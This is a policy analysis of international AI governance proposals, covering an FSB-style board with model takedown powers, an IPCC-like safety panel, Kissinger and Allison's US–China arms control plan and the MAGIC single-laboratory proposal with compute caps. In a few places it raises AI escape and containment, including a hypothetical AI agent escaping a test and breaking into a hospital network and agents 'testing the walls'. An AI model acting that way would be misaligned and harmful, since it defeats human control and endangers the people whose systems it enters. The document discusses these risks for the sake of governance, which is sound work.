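G20 leaders created the FSB at their London summit in April 2009 to replace an older forum. Its members are senior officials from finance ministries, central banks and regulators in the G20 countries, Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. International bodies such as the European Central Bank also belong. Six regional groups consult officials in another 70 countries and jurisdictions.

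The FSB describes its work in three stages. Members look for weaknesses that could spread through the financial system, agree on policies to deal with them, and then monitor whether everyone has put the policies into practice. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, a committee handles the third stage by running peer reviews, in which members examine each other, and reporting on their progress.

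The FSB has no founding treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. Members commit to carrying them out under their own laws. Brookings (2016) concluded that much of the responsibility for implementing decisions would inevitably rest with the members as long as the FSB remained a network of national authorities.

For example, the FSB publishes a yearly list of roughly 30 banks whose failure could endanger the world financial system. Under the international standard, each should hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion in such assets and a 2% requirement needs an extra $20 billion from shareholders or profits. But national regulators, not the FSB, impose the requirement and punish banks that fail to meet it. If a country ignored the standard, the FSB could publish the fact and the other members could complain.

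This informal arrangement has advantages, since the officials who agree on a policy are often the ones who will apply it at home, and they don't need to wait for a treaty. But it depends on the members wanting roughly the same thing.

### Could the new board take down a dangerous model?

Most of what Bremmer and Suleyman want from the Geotechnology Stability Board follows the model of the Financial Stability Board. Experts and national regulators would look for weaknesses, share information and coordinate their response to an AI crisis. They would deal directly with the most important technology companies, much as financial regulators do with the largest banks. This would make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving its headquarters.

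Financial regulators decide which banks are systemically important by scoring them on size, links to other institutions, how hard they would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business, with equal weight for each. An AI version might count a company's users and the other businesses that depend on its models. It would easily identify OpenAI but miss a small team that put a dangerous model on the internet.

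Bremmer and Suleyman want the new board to have a much stronger power for cases where someone uploads an extremely dangerous model. The board must have the authority and the ability to take the model down, or to direct national authorities to do so. They accept that "some level of online censorship will be necessary". The FSB has no comparable power, since it can't close a bank or order a government to close one. Eurasia Group's shorter account of the new board leaves out the takedown power.

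Suppose someone uploads such a model to a website run by an American company. The board could ask the company to remove it, and many companies would agree within the hour. If the company refused, the board would need to ask the US government, which could order the removal only if a domestic law allowed it. The uploader might then argue in court that the order violated the right to free speech. A board like the FSB could recommend that every member pass a suitable law, but it could not force a removal in a country without one.

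In a workable version, the members would pass national laws in advance requiring their authorities to act once the board decided that a model met an agreed definition of danger. The European Union already has something similar for terrorist content. Since June 2022, an authority in any member state has been able to order a website based anywhere in the Union to remove such material within an hour. However, that system rests on binding EU law, with courts to settle disputes, and the FSB has neither.

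Even a perfect legal order may come too late to contain a leaked model. Meta's Llama-1 leaked within days of its release in early 2023, and people shared it as a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so no single company could delete it. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection could download in just under three hours. The FSB, by contrast, normally works through annual programmes and peer reviews.

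A takedown could still keep a model away from people who would not look for a torrent. To stop models spreading among those who would, Bremmer and Suleyman suggest that the United States and China might cooperate in using "interventionist cybertools". They don't explain the phrase, but it presumably includes breaking into computers to disable or delete models. Either government would need a great deal of trust to accept intrusions by the other's hackers, even for a good cause.

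Bremmer and Suleyman also do not say who would decide that a model was "extremely dangerous", or by what test. The board's power to act would depend on that definition, and governments could abuse a vague one, because some regard a chatbot that discusses their politics freely as extremely dangerous. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposed a more modest AI forum that stays closer to the FSB. It would meet under the G20 and develop common standards for national regulators to apply independently. It would be much easier to create, but it could do nothing about the uploaded model unless a national regulator chose to act.

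### No gaps, and little political will

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, since one escaped model could do damage everywhere. Governance must therefore, they say, have "no gaps". They contrast this with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where efforts add up, so a country that does nothing reduces the total but does not cancel the work of the others.

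Near the end of the article, Bremmer and Suleyman admit that political will is lacking and that few powerful groups favour containing AI. If so, their plan seems to fail by its own standard. A coalition of 150 countries would be very hard to assemble, and if AI governance is only as strong as its weakest link, that coalition would achieve almost nothing.

The claim about the weakest link is probably too strong. Suppose that 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If good rules eliminated the risk at half of those developers, the chance would fall to about 10%, which is still alarming but a large improvement. The benefit would be smaller if reckless developers moved to countries without rules. Even so, governments have a reason to start before everyone has joined.

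Bremmer and Suleyman want to make it easy for countries to join but penalize those that leave. A cautious government will consider the penalties before it joins. Bremmer and Suleyman do not say what these would be or who would impose them. The trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose would be one option.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis has made the consequences of inaction too serious to ignore. The FSB's history supports this, since the G20 set it up after the banking system had nearly collapsed. But a technoprudential body is supposed to prevent the first disaster, so if governments create it only afterwards, the precautionary principle will already have failed once. A realistic supporter might draft the laws in advance and hope that the crisis is survivable but still frightens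 people into acting.

### Earlier work, and companies that write their own rules

One published letter complained, largely fairly, that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored earlier policy work. They discuss the EU's AI Act, Britain's voluntary approach and the G7's talks on AI, and they call for a new framework "from scratch", but they do not mention the OECD's 2019 AI principles or UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. Neither document is binding, so Bremmer and Suleyman could reasonably have found them inadequate. But anyone proposing a new global institution ought to ask why few of the many countries that endorsed those texts changed their behaviour.

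The more serious worry is that companies would use their seats to write rules that suit them. Bremmer writes in his summary of the proposal, GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, that private businesses have "little incentive to self-regulate", yet the plan would have them help draft the regulations. Bremmer and Suleyman think this would produce better rules and fewer bitter disputes than waiting for companies to go too far and then punishing them.

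Besides the government veto, Bremmer and Suleyman include other safeguards. They want independent groups to take part, and they warn governments to guard against regulatory capture. They also want regulators to have direct access to important models, supported by skilled staff. This access is probably the most useful safeguard, because regulators who can test a model don't have to rely on its developer's claims, as scientists or trade unionists without access often would.

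Bremmer and Suleyman's example of a good mixed forum is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 and which also includes charities and research institutions. Suleyman was one of its first co-chairs. The example is not reassuring, because the campaign group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

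President Trump and the heads of the companies signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026, an arrangement much like the one the 2023 article had recommended. But Görgen argues that, with no public authority to enforce it, the accord turned self-regulation into state policy. It also falls short by the standard Bremmer and Suleyman applied to the voluntary pledges of July 2023, which Suleyman's own company signed and which they called welcome but no substitute for binding law.

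### The International Panel on AI Safety

In September 2023, Axios reported that Suleyman was telling Silicon Valley and Washington that governments should license powerful AI systems (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023). But on 19 October, he and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued in the Financial Times that lawmakers first had to understand what they were regulating (*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, 2023). They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in time for the British summit at Bletchley Park.

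Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment published a summary of the plan. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote it with five others, including Bremmer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was then Carnegie's president. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrower panel than the scientific body in the Foreign Affairs article. It would study only safety and security, and leave other questions to other organisations. Experts from around the world would regularly assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving and when it might reach particular milestones. They would have no power to regulate or make policy.

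Computer scientists and researchers, rather than diplomats or political appointees, would lead IPAIS, so governments would have less control over it than they have over the IPCC's summaries.

The IPCC summarises published research, which anyone can read and check, but Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to find out which AI models existed, what their technical specifications were, and who was using them where. Companies keep much of this secret, so the panel would be "a trusted body to report into" and would protect the companies' intellectual property to make them comfortable sharing details. If a company refused, the panel would collect whatever was public.

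This could give the panel better evidence than any outsider had, but readers could not check its most important conclusions. The panel would also depend on the goodwill of the companies it assessed, since a company that disliked one report could share less for the next. The seven authors wanted the panel to have complete independence and stable funding, but did not say where the money would come from or how the panel would avoid political controversy.

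The two documents also differ slightly on the panel's work. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that it would avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of primary research. In the Carnegie summary, the panel would help produce measures of AI where none existed and develop new international benchmarks. Designing a good benchmark is research, and it is often contentious because companies will advertise their scores.

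Governments at the summit asked for an international scientific report, though it is hard to say how much the IPAIS proposal influenced them. Rishi Sunak had announced a similar idea the day before Carnegie published the summary, and the press had reported his plans a week earlier. Like the proposed panel, the resulting International AI Safety Report focuses on safety, is led by scientists and has no regulatory power, but it has not become a body that companies report to.

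### Bremmer and Suleyman since 2023

Bremmer and Suleyman's December 2023 article for F&D kept the five principles, which it offered "as a start", and the idea of making companies parties to international agreements. It no longer named the three bodies, and nobody has set up the Geotechnology Stability Board. When the article appeared, Bremmer had already joined the UN advisory body that later decided against an agency. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run its new AI division.

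By 2026 Bremmer was discouraged. In a video of 31 August, *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (Bremmer, 2026), he examined why almost nobody was governing AI. Four weeks later, in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (Bremmer, 2026), he said that the United States and China were heading towards confrontation on AI rather than cooperation. The 2023 article had called theirs the most important international relationship in AI.

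Bremmer and Suleyman also seem to fear different things. Bremmer wrote in 2023 that he saw the real catastrophic threat as people using AI for malicious or unintended purposes, rather than AI escaping control. In September 2026 he argued in *The AI risks being ignored* (Bremmer, 2026) that the risks dominating the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about. That same week Suleyman told the BBC that AI needed tighter guardrails because unmanaged systems could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*.

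Suleyman has kept working on verification. He introduces a later essay, *AI Containment: 10 practical steps*, on his website by observing that AI agents had started "testing the walls" that year. He wants "provable verification" to make containment a branch of engineering. In 2023 he and Bremmer had hoped to verify chips and data centres through a deal between the United States and China, but engineers can at least begin work on provable verification without one.

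## Kissinger and Allison's proposal for US–China arms control

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison gave a deal between the United States and China priority over almost everything else, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman wanted such a deal, with a third party policing the guardrails, as one of three institutions. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 October 2023, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Presidents Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI the following month. They also called, in half a sentence, for an agency comparable to the IAEA as the last of several steps.

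Kissinger, who was 100, had negotiated the first limits on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union and prepared the American opening to China. Allison had worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon. After two years of discussing AI with technology leaders, they concluded that nobody could say how likely a catastrophe was, but that governments knew enough to start acting. Most of the article covers nuclear history, and its argument depends on why one early plan failed and later ones succeeded.

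### The Baruch Plan and the treaties that came later

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested sharing the monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the three could stop the weapons from spreading further. President Truman asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out the details. Acheson concluded that an international authority should own all atomic weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs and secrets, and no country could build weapons or make weapons-grade material.

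The financier Bernard Baruch took this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Kissinger and Allison say that the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, but they do not explain why. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed. Gromyko proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

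Later agreements required much less. The two superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, limited missile defences in 1972, and eventually cut the number of missile launchers. They kept their weapons and their freedom to decide when to use them. Kissinger and Allison considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most important agreement, because both governments thought that a world with many nuclear powers would be more dangerous for them.

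Allison restated the argument in 2024 in *The National Insecurity of AI*, which gives the clearest account of this shared interest. Each superpower most wanted to be the only nuclear power, then one of two, then one of a few. They could therefore compete with each other while working together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had feared that there would be about 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today.

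Allison's other example is the electronic lock that stops anyone from firing an American nuclear weapon without the right code. Although the United States did not want Soviet weapons to be more effective, it had an interest in the Soviet Union fitting similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities.

The history is less encouraging about timing. The superpowers banned atmospheric nuclear tests and set up their first hotline in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. Kissinger and Allison describe the two governments learning restraint as it became clear that neither could win. If the United States and China need a similar scare before they agree on limits, early talks may achieve little.

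### Why they rejected a pause, a ban and a global agency

Kissinger and Allison thought that three popular ideas would fail as the Baruch Plan had: Elon Musk's six-month pause, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish advanced AI, and Gary Marcus's global agency. They wrote that all three would require leading states "to subordinate their own sovereignty". They argued that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built their own nuclear bombs, although the United States had promised to defend them.

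This is a strong argument against a ban, because a country that obeyed one could lose everything if its rival cheated. It is weaker against the other two proposals. A six-month pause would set the leader back by at most six months, and the agency that Marcus first described would mainly have given advice and done research, whereas Baruch's authority would have owned every atomic bomb in the world.

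Biological weapons are a partial exception to the historical claim. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union then joined a treaty banning such weapons. But the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union was able to expand its own programme in secret after signing.

The 1972 treaty on missile defences, one of Kissinger and Allison's examples, held for three decades. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted missile defences but accepted limits on them, partly because each could watch the other's sites by satellite. So great powers will accept limits on their freedom, at least when their rival accepts the same limits and they can check for themselves. They are much less willing to accept limits first or to leave the decision to somebody else.

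### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison warned against copying nuclear arms control too closely. They gave three differences.

Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. These companies compete fiercely, and Kissinger and Allison expected them to give too little weight to the national interest. In 2024, Allison went further, calling it "sheer fantasy" that the United States would nationalise its leading AI companies. He thought that without a major catastrophe, the country would limit AI no better than it had limited social media.

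A president cannot credibly promise Beijing restraint that he cannot impose at home, which is a problem for any arms control proposal. Allison was probably too pessimistic about this power, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and a treaty would require longer-lasting control over every company.

AI is also digital, which makes it harder for inspectors to count than physical warheads. Kissinger and Allison called its essence "conceptual". Critics had raised much the same objection to OpenAI's proposed inspectorate, though it applies better to finished models than to the chips that train them. Kissinger and Allison seem to have partly accepted this, since they wanted the United States to keep assessing the computing capacity needed to train models such as GPT-4.

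The last difference is speed. Arms control developed over decades, but some experts told Kissinger and Allison that machines might begin to set their own objectives within five years, or by 2028. The two men concluded that there was no time for lengthy negotiations, and that countries had to agree on restraints before building AI into their armed forces and other security systems.

### From a national commission to an agency

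Their plan has five parts, although the first two could begin at the same time:

1. The president and Congress would appoint a commission of former leaders from business, politics, the military and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including a test for extreme risks before a company released a new model.
2. Biden and Xi would talk face to face. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it stopped its companies from exporting the danger.
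3. The two leaders would create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and other experts. Its members would not formally represent their governments, so they could speak more freely.
4. Governments would negotiate an international framework, starting with the countries that had advanced AI programmes.
5. The same negotiations would set up an agency comparable to the IAEA.

The early steps are easy, and they would be useful even if the later ones never happened. The United States can run safety tests without China's consent. Biden's executive order, issued 17 days after the article, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results.

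The proposal is surprisingly vague, though, about what an agreement would limit. The Cold War treaties limited launchers, warheads and missile defences, and negotiators argued for years about how to count them. Kissinger and Allison do not say whether the United States and China should limit the size of training runs, the spread of certain models, the use of AI in weapons, or something else. They also give no compute threshold or test for deciding which systems the agreement would cover. Perhaps they meant the leaders and scientists to work this out, but that would take a long negotiation, and they said there was no time for one.

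### Does the final agency escape their own objection?

Kissinger and Allison dismissed Marcus's agency because it would limit the sovereignty of leading states, but ended by proposing one of their own. Part of the difference is that their agency would oversee an agreement the leading states had already made, whereas Baruch asked the Soviet Union to trust an authority before it and the United States had agreed on anything.

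The comparison with the IAEA also supports Kissinger and Allison's proposal. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their peaceful facilities the IAEA may inspect, so they give up very little sovereignty. An exact copy for AI would let the United States and China choose which of their own facilities to open, while inspectors made sure that nobody else caught up. The two leading states might well accept that arrangement, and the objection about sovereignty would not apply to it.

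But most of the dangerous models would then be in the two countries with the least inspection. An agency that could inspect American and Chinese laboratories without consent would protect the world better, but it would face the argument about sovereignty. Kissinger and Allison do not say which kind of agency they had in mind.

A third possibility is for the two countries to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991. Each government gave up some secrecy in return for its rival doing the same. Mutual inspection fits the history in the article better than an IAEA does, and it doesn't require an international agency. The agency's main job might then be to inspect other countries.

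### Asking for China's help while denying it chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, partly to stop it from leading in AI. In July 2023 China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Kissinger and Allison mention that China was behind in making advanced chips but do not mention the export controls.

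The main objection in The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published during the week of the Biden–Xi summit, was that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help build a new non-proliferation system while running controls aimed at China. The article argued that people were using "containment" for two incompatible aims, holding back a rival country and keeping a dangerous technology safe for everyone. The United States can pursue the first without China but needs China for the second.

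The Cold War suggests that export controls seriously hinder arms control but don't rule it out. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years, and negotiated every major arms treaty of the period while those restrictions were in place. But the Soviet Union did not need American parts to build its missiles, whereas China wants to buy the same chips that an AI agreement would probably have to count. China could reasonably suspect that any limit on computing was another way to keep it in second place, as the Soviet Union had suspected of the Baruch Plan.

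The United States might also offer to sell China more chips if China let inspectors see how its data centres used them. But this offer loses value as China learns to make its own. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy from Nvidia because it was building up its own industry. He also guessed that China was many years behind. AsiaOne reported both remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

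The Strategist proposed starting instead with the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It was founded after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members could also control exports of AI models that help people build such weapons. That would be quicker than a treaty between rivals, but China, one of the two countries that matter most, is not a member.

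### Are two countries enough?

Kissinger and Allison thought that only the United States and China had the people, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated models. Three years later, this still looked about right as a description of who trains the leading models. But those models also depend on suppliers elsewhere. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could help enforce an agreement or undermine it, but neither would take part in a private conversation between the American and Chinese presidents.

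The bigger problem is that the US and China have a weaker shared interest in non-proliferation than the US and the Soviet Union had. Neither Cold War superpower wanted other countries to have nuclear bombs, and both pressured their own allies not to build them. With AI, the American and Chinese governments both want the rest of the world to use their companies' products, which bring in money and influence. China founded WAICO partly for this purpose. Some Chinese and American companies also publish their models' weights. The two countries may still share a narrow interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a virus, away from terrorists. An agreement on that would be a good place to begin, but it would cover much less than "non-proliferation" suggests.

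Other critics reject the nuclear comparison itself. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would be an information technology, and that strategists should study how governments managed or failed to control earlier ones. Encryption is a discouraging example. The United States tried for years to restrict exports of strong encryption but had mostly given up by 2000 because the software spread anyway.

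The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, objects that the AI race depends on computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to cover. This is a fair criticism of treaties that count finished missiles, but less so of nuclear safeguards, which track uranium long before anyone makes a weapon from it. Safeguards are a closer model for tracking chips, although nobody has a method for inspecting talent.

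When critics called talks with China "a fool's errand," Allison replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had been even deadlier enemies and had still found common interests, which is a good reason to try. But the same essay reports that American security experts almost unanimously believed the United States had to stay ahead in AI, and Allison assumed that Xi wanted the same for China.

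### Three meetings under Biden

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Both governments recorded the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting. Kissinger, who died two weeks after the summit, had seen Xi in Beijing that July, but officials prepare these meetings for months, so it is hard to say whether the article had any effect.

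The one-day talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. The Strategist's objection had proved to be a practical problem, since the export controls came up as soon as the two governments met.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this agreement, too, in their written accounts. It fits Kissinger and Allison's theory closely because, as with the electronic locks, each country is safer if the other keeps control of its own weapons. The promise was also easy to make. The United States had announced the same policy for itself in 2022, so only China's commitment was new, and neither country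 offered the other a way to check compliance.

Nothing came of the official advisory group of scientists. Western and Chinese researchers did meet without their governments' formal backing, and in Beijing in March 2024 some of the best known among them signed a list of "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Such a group can find out where experts agree, but no government leader has promised to listen to its advice.

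### The dialogue and the incident channel

Interest in safety fell in Washington after President Trump took office in January 2025. According to NIPP, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later the government cancelled a Biden-era rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect.

The subject came back when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same wording, so these are written commitments by both governments, although neither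 is a treaty. (The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list calls it AI.)

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

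An incident channel could be very useful, though the most valuable warnings will often be the most embarrassing to send. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. A quick message explaining that this was an accident might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the message would also reveal to China what the agent could do and which weakness it had used, and the company might not have told Washington yet.

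The channel also has no public threshold for its use. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which AI incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning. By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would answer the messages or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled this in private, and a channel with a vague rule is better than no channel. But in an emergency, the person on duty should not first have to work out whether the incident qualifies.

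Kissinger and Allison hoped that dialogue between the US and China would lead toward global governance, but the US government has ruled out this last step of their plan. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

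Bessent's plans for the dialogue were modest but sensible. On 10 November 2026 he said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the nearest thing yet to sharing the design of a safety lock for warheads. Sharing safety methods is harder with AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. Tests for dangerous capabilities are probably safer to share, though a rival could still learn from them what to look for.

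Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned there that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but does not specify them.

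Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is one official's spoken account, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

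Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that it covered "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a general to order an attack in which a thousand drones chose their own targets, leaving machines to make most of the decisions about whom to kill. Governments that wanted a binding rule would have to choose one version and find a way to check compliance, which would be difficult because a drone looks the same whether or not somebody is supervising it.

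Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip restrictions again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Biden's government had also tightened them in October 2023, four days after Kissinger and Allison's article appeared. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement, and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

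## MAGIC, a single international laboratory for advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one international laboratory should be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute. The proposal was somewhat like the Baruch Plan, which had asked great powers to hand their most powerful technology to an international authority. Kissinger and Allison, also writing in October 2023, believed that no great power would do so.

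Jason Hausenloy was at an international school in Singapore, Andrea Miotti worked for Conjecture, an AI company in London, and Claire Dennis was at Princeton University. They say they do not consider whether governments would agree to the ban, the question that Kissinger and Allison thought decisive. Setting it aside freed them to work out what a monopoly would need. Miotti and Akash Wasil restated the plan later that month in *Taking control*, which they addressed to the governments about to meet at Bletchley Park.

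### The case for one laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues object to auditing a model only after someone has trained it. They think a system could improve rapidly during training, so somebody has to watch the whole run and be able to stop it, just as governments regulate biological weapons before a company engineers one.

This is a good argument for supervising training, but inspectors with the power to shut training down could do that inside several companies. The case for a single laboratory rests more on the effects of competition. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to cost more and do less, so a careful company would lose customers to a careless one. A laboratory with no rivals could work slowly without that risk.

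MAGIC would use the time to change how people build AI. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs with limits that researchers could prove. It would make the models slightly more capable only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate was "cognitive emulation", which tries to keep a system predictable by making it imitate human reasoning. Conjecture was itself pursuing this approach. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there was little evidence for any of these designs.

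The laboratory would be isolated from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. After leaving, they could not do similar work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. But Soviet spies inside that project passed on enough information for the first Soviet bomb to be a close copy of an American one. The example shows that a government can hide a project from the public much more easily than from a determined rival.

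Finally, under the plan, many countries would support the laboratory and share the benefits. MAGIC would first build narrow systems for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A discovery costs almost nothing to copy, so every member could have it. Later, if general systems proved safe, members would divide the profits from automating work, though the plan includes no formula for doing so.

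If MAGIC found a cure for a cancer and published it, non-member countries would benefit too and would have less reason to join. To make the cure an incentive, members would have to withhold it from sick people in other countries, or at least charge them more. *Taking control* relies more on penalties. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and might face sanctions.

### Cloud providers, chips and a kill switch

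Members would first order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues say this would need no new monitoring within a country, because these companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That may be true of a start-up that rents from Amazon, but Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be policing itself. Hausenloy and colleagues do want member countries to verify each other's enforcement, which they compare to IAEA inspections.

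The second layer is control of chips. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exporting the chips, their designs and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, that probably about 30 organisations worldwide could at the time assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

The paper suggests two limits. National authorities would monitor and audit any run above the lower "Frontier Threshold", and runs above the "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. *Taking control* calls these the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, and has MAGIC set them. A company working between the two would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. It might show, for example, that tricking its model into ignoring safeguards would cost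 an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts don't know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. Unless regulators accepted weaker evidence for weaker models, runs between the thresholds would in practice be banned too.

*Taking control* also asks governments to build a "kill switch", meaning the people and procedures to halt a training run or withdraw a model quickly. Officials would hold drills every few months, for example by getting OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The kill switch is probably the most practical part of the plan, since a single country could build one without a treaty or a new laboratory.

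Under the proposed timetable, one major country would adopt a compute cap immediately, a treaty would be presented at a summit six months after Bletchley, and most of the leading AI powers would sign it within a year. The summit took place on schedule in Seoul, but no treaty was presented.

### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned

Both papers suggest banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of thumb for a language model's training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) shows what that would have allowed. For a model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens, it gives:

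6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is 84% of the limit. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released three months earlier, had these dimensions, so the limit would have narrowly allowed it.

The cap would have outlawed the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had been selling for seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the cap. Miotti and Wasil describe the cap as "around the size of ChatGPT", which fits the free version of the time much better than the paid one that ran on GPT-4.

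*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives compute figures for two later models whose weights anyone can download. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their leading models, so the figures for those are less certain. Belfield's 2025 proposal put the largest runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the leading models of 2026 probably used about that much or more.

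| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the MAGIC limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Llama 2, largest version (2023) | 8 × 10²³ | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
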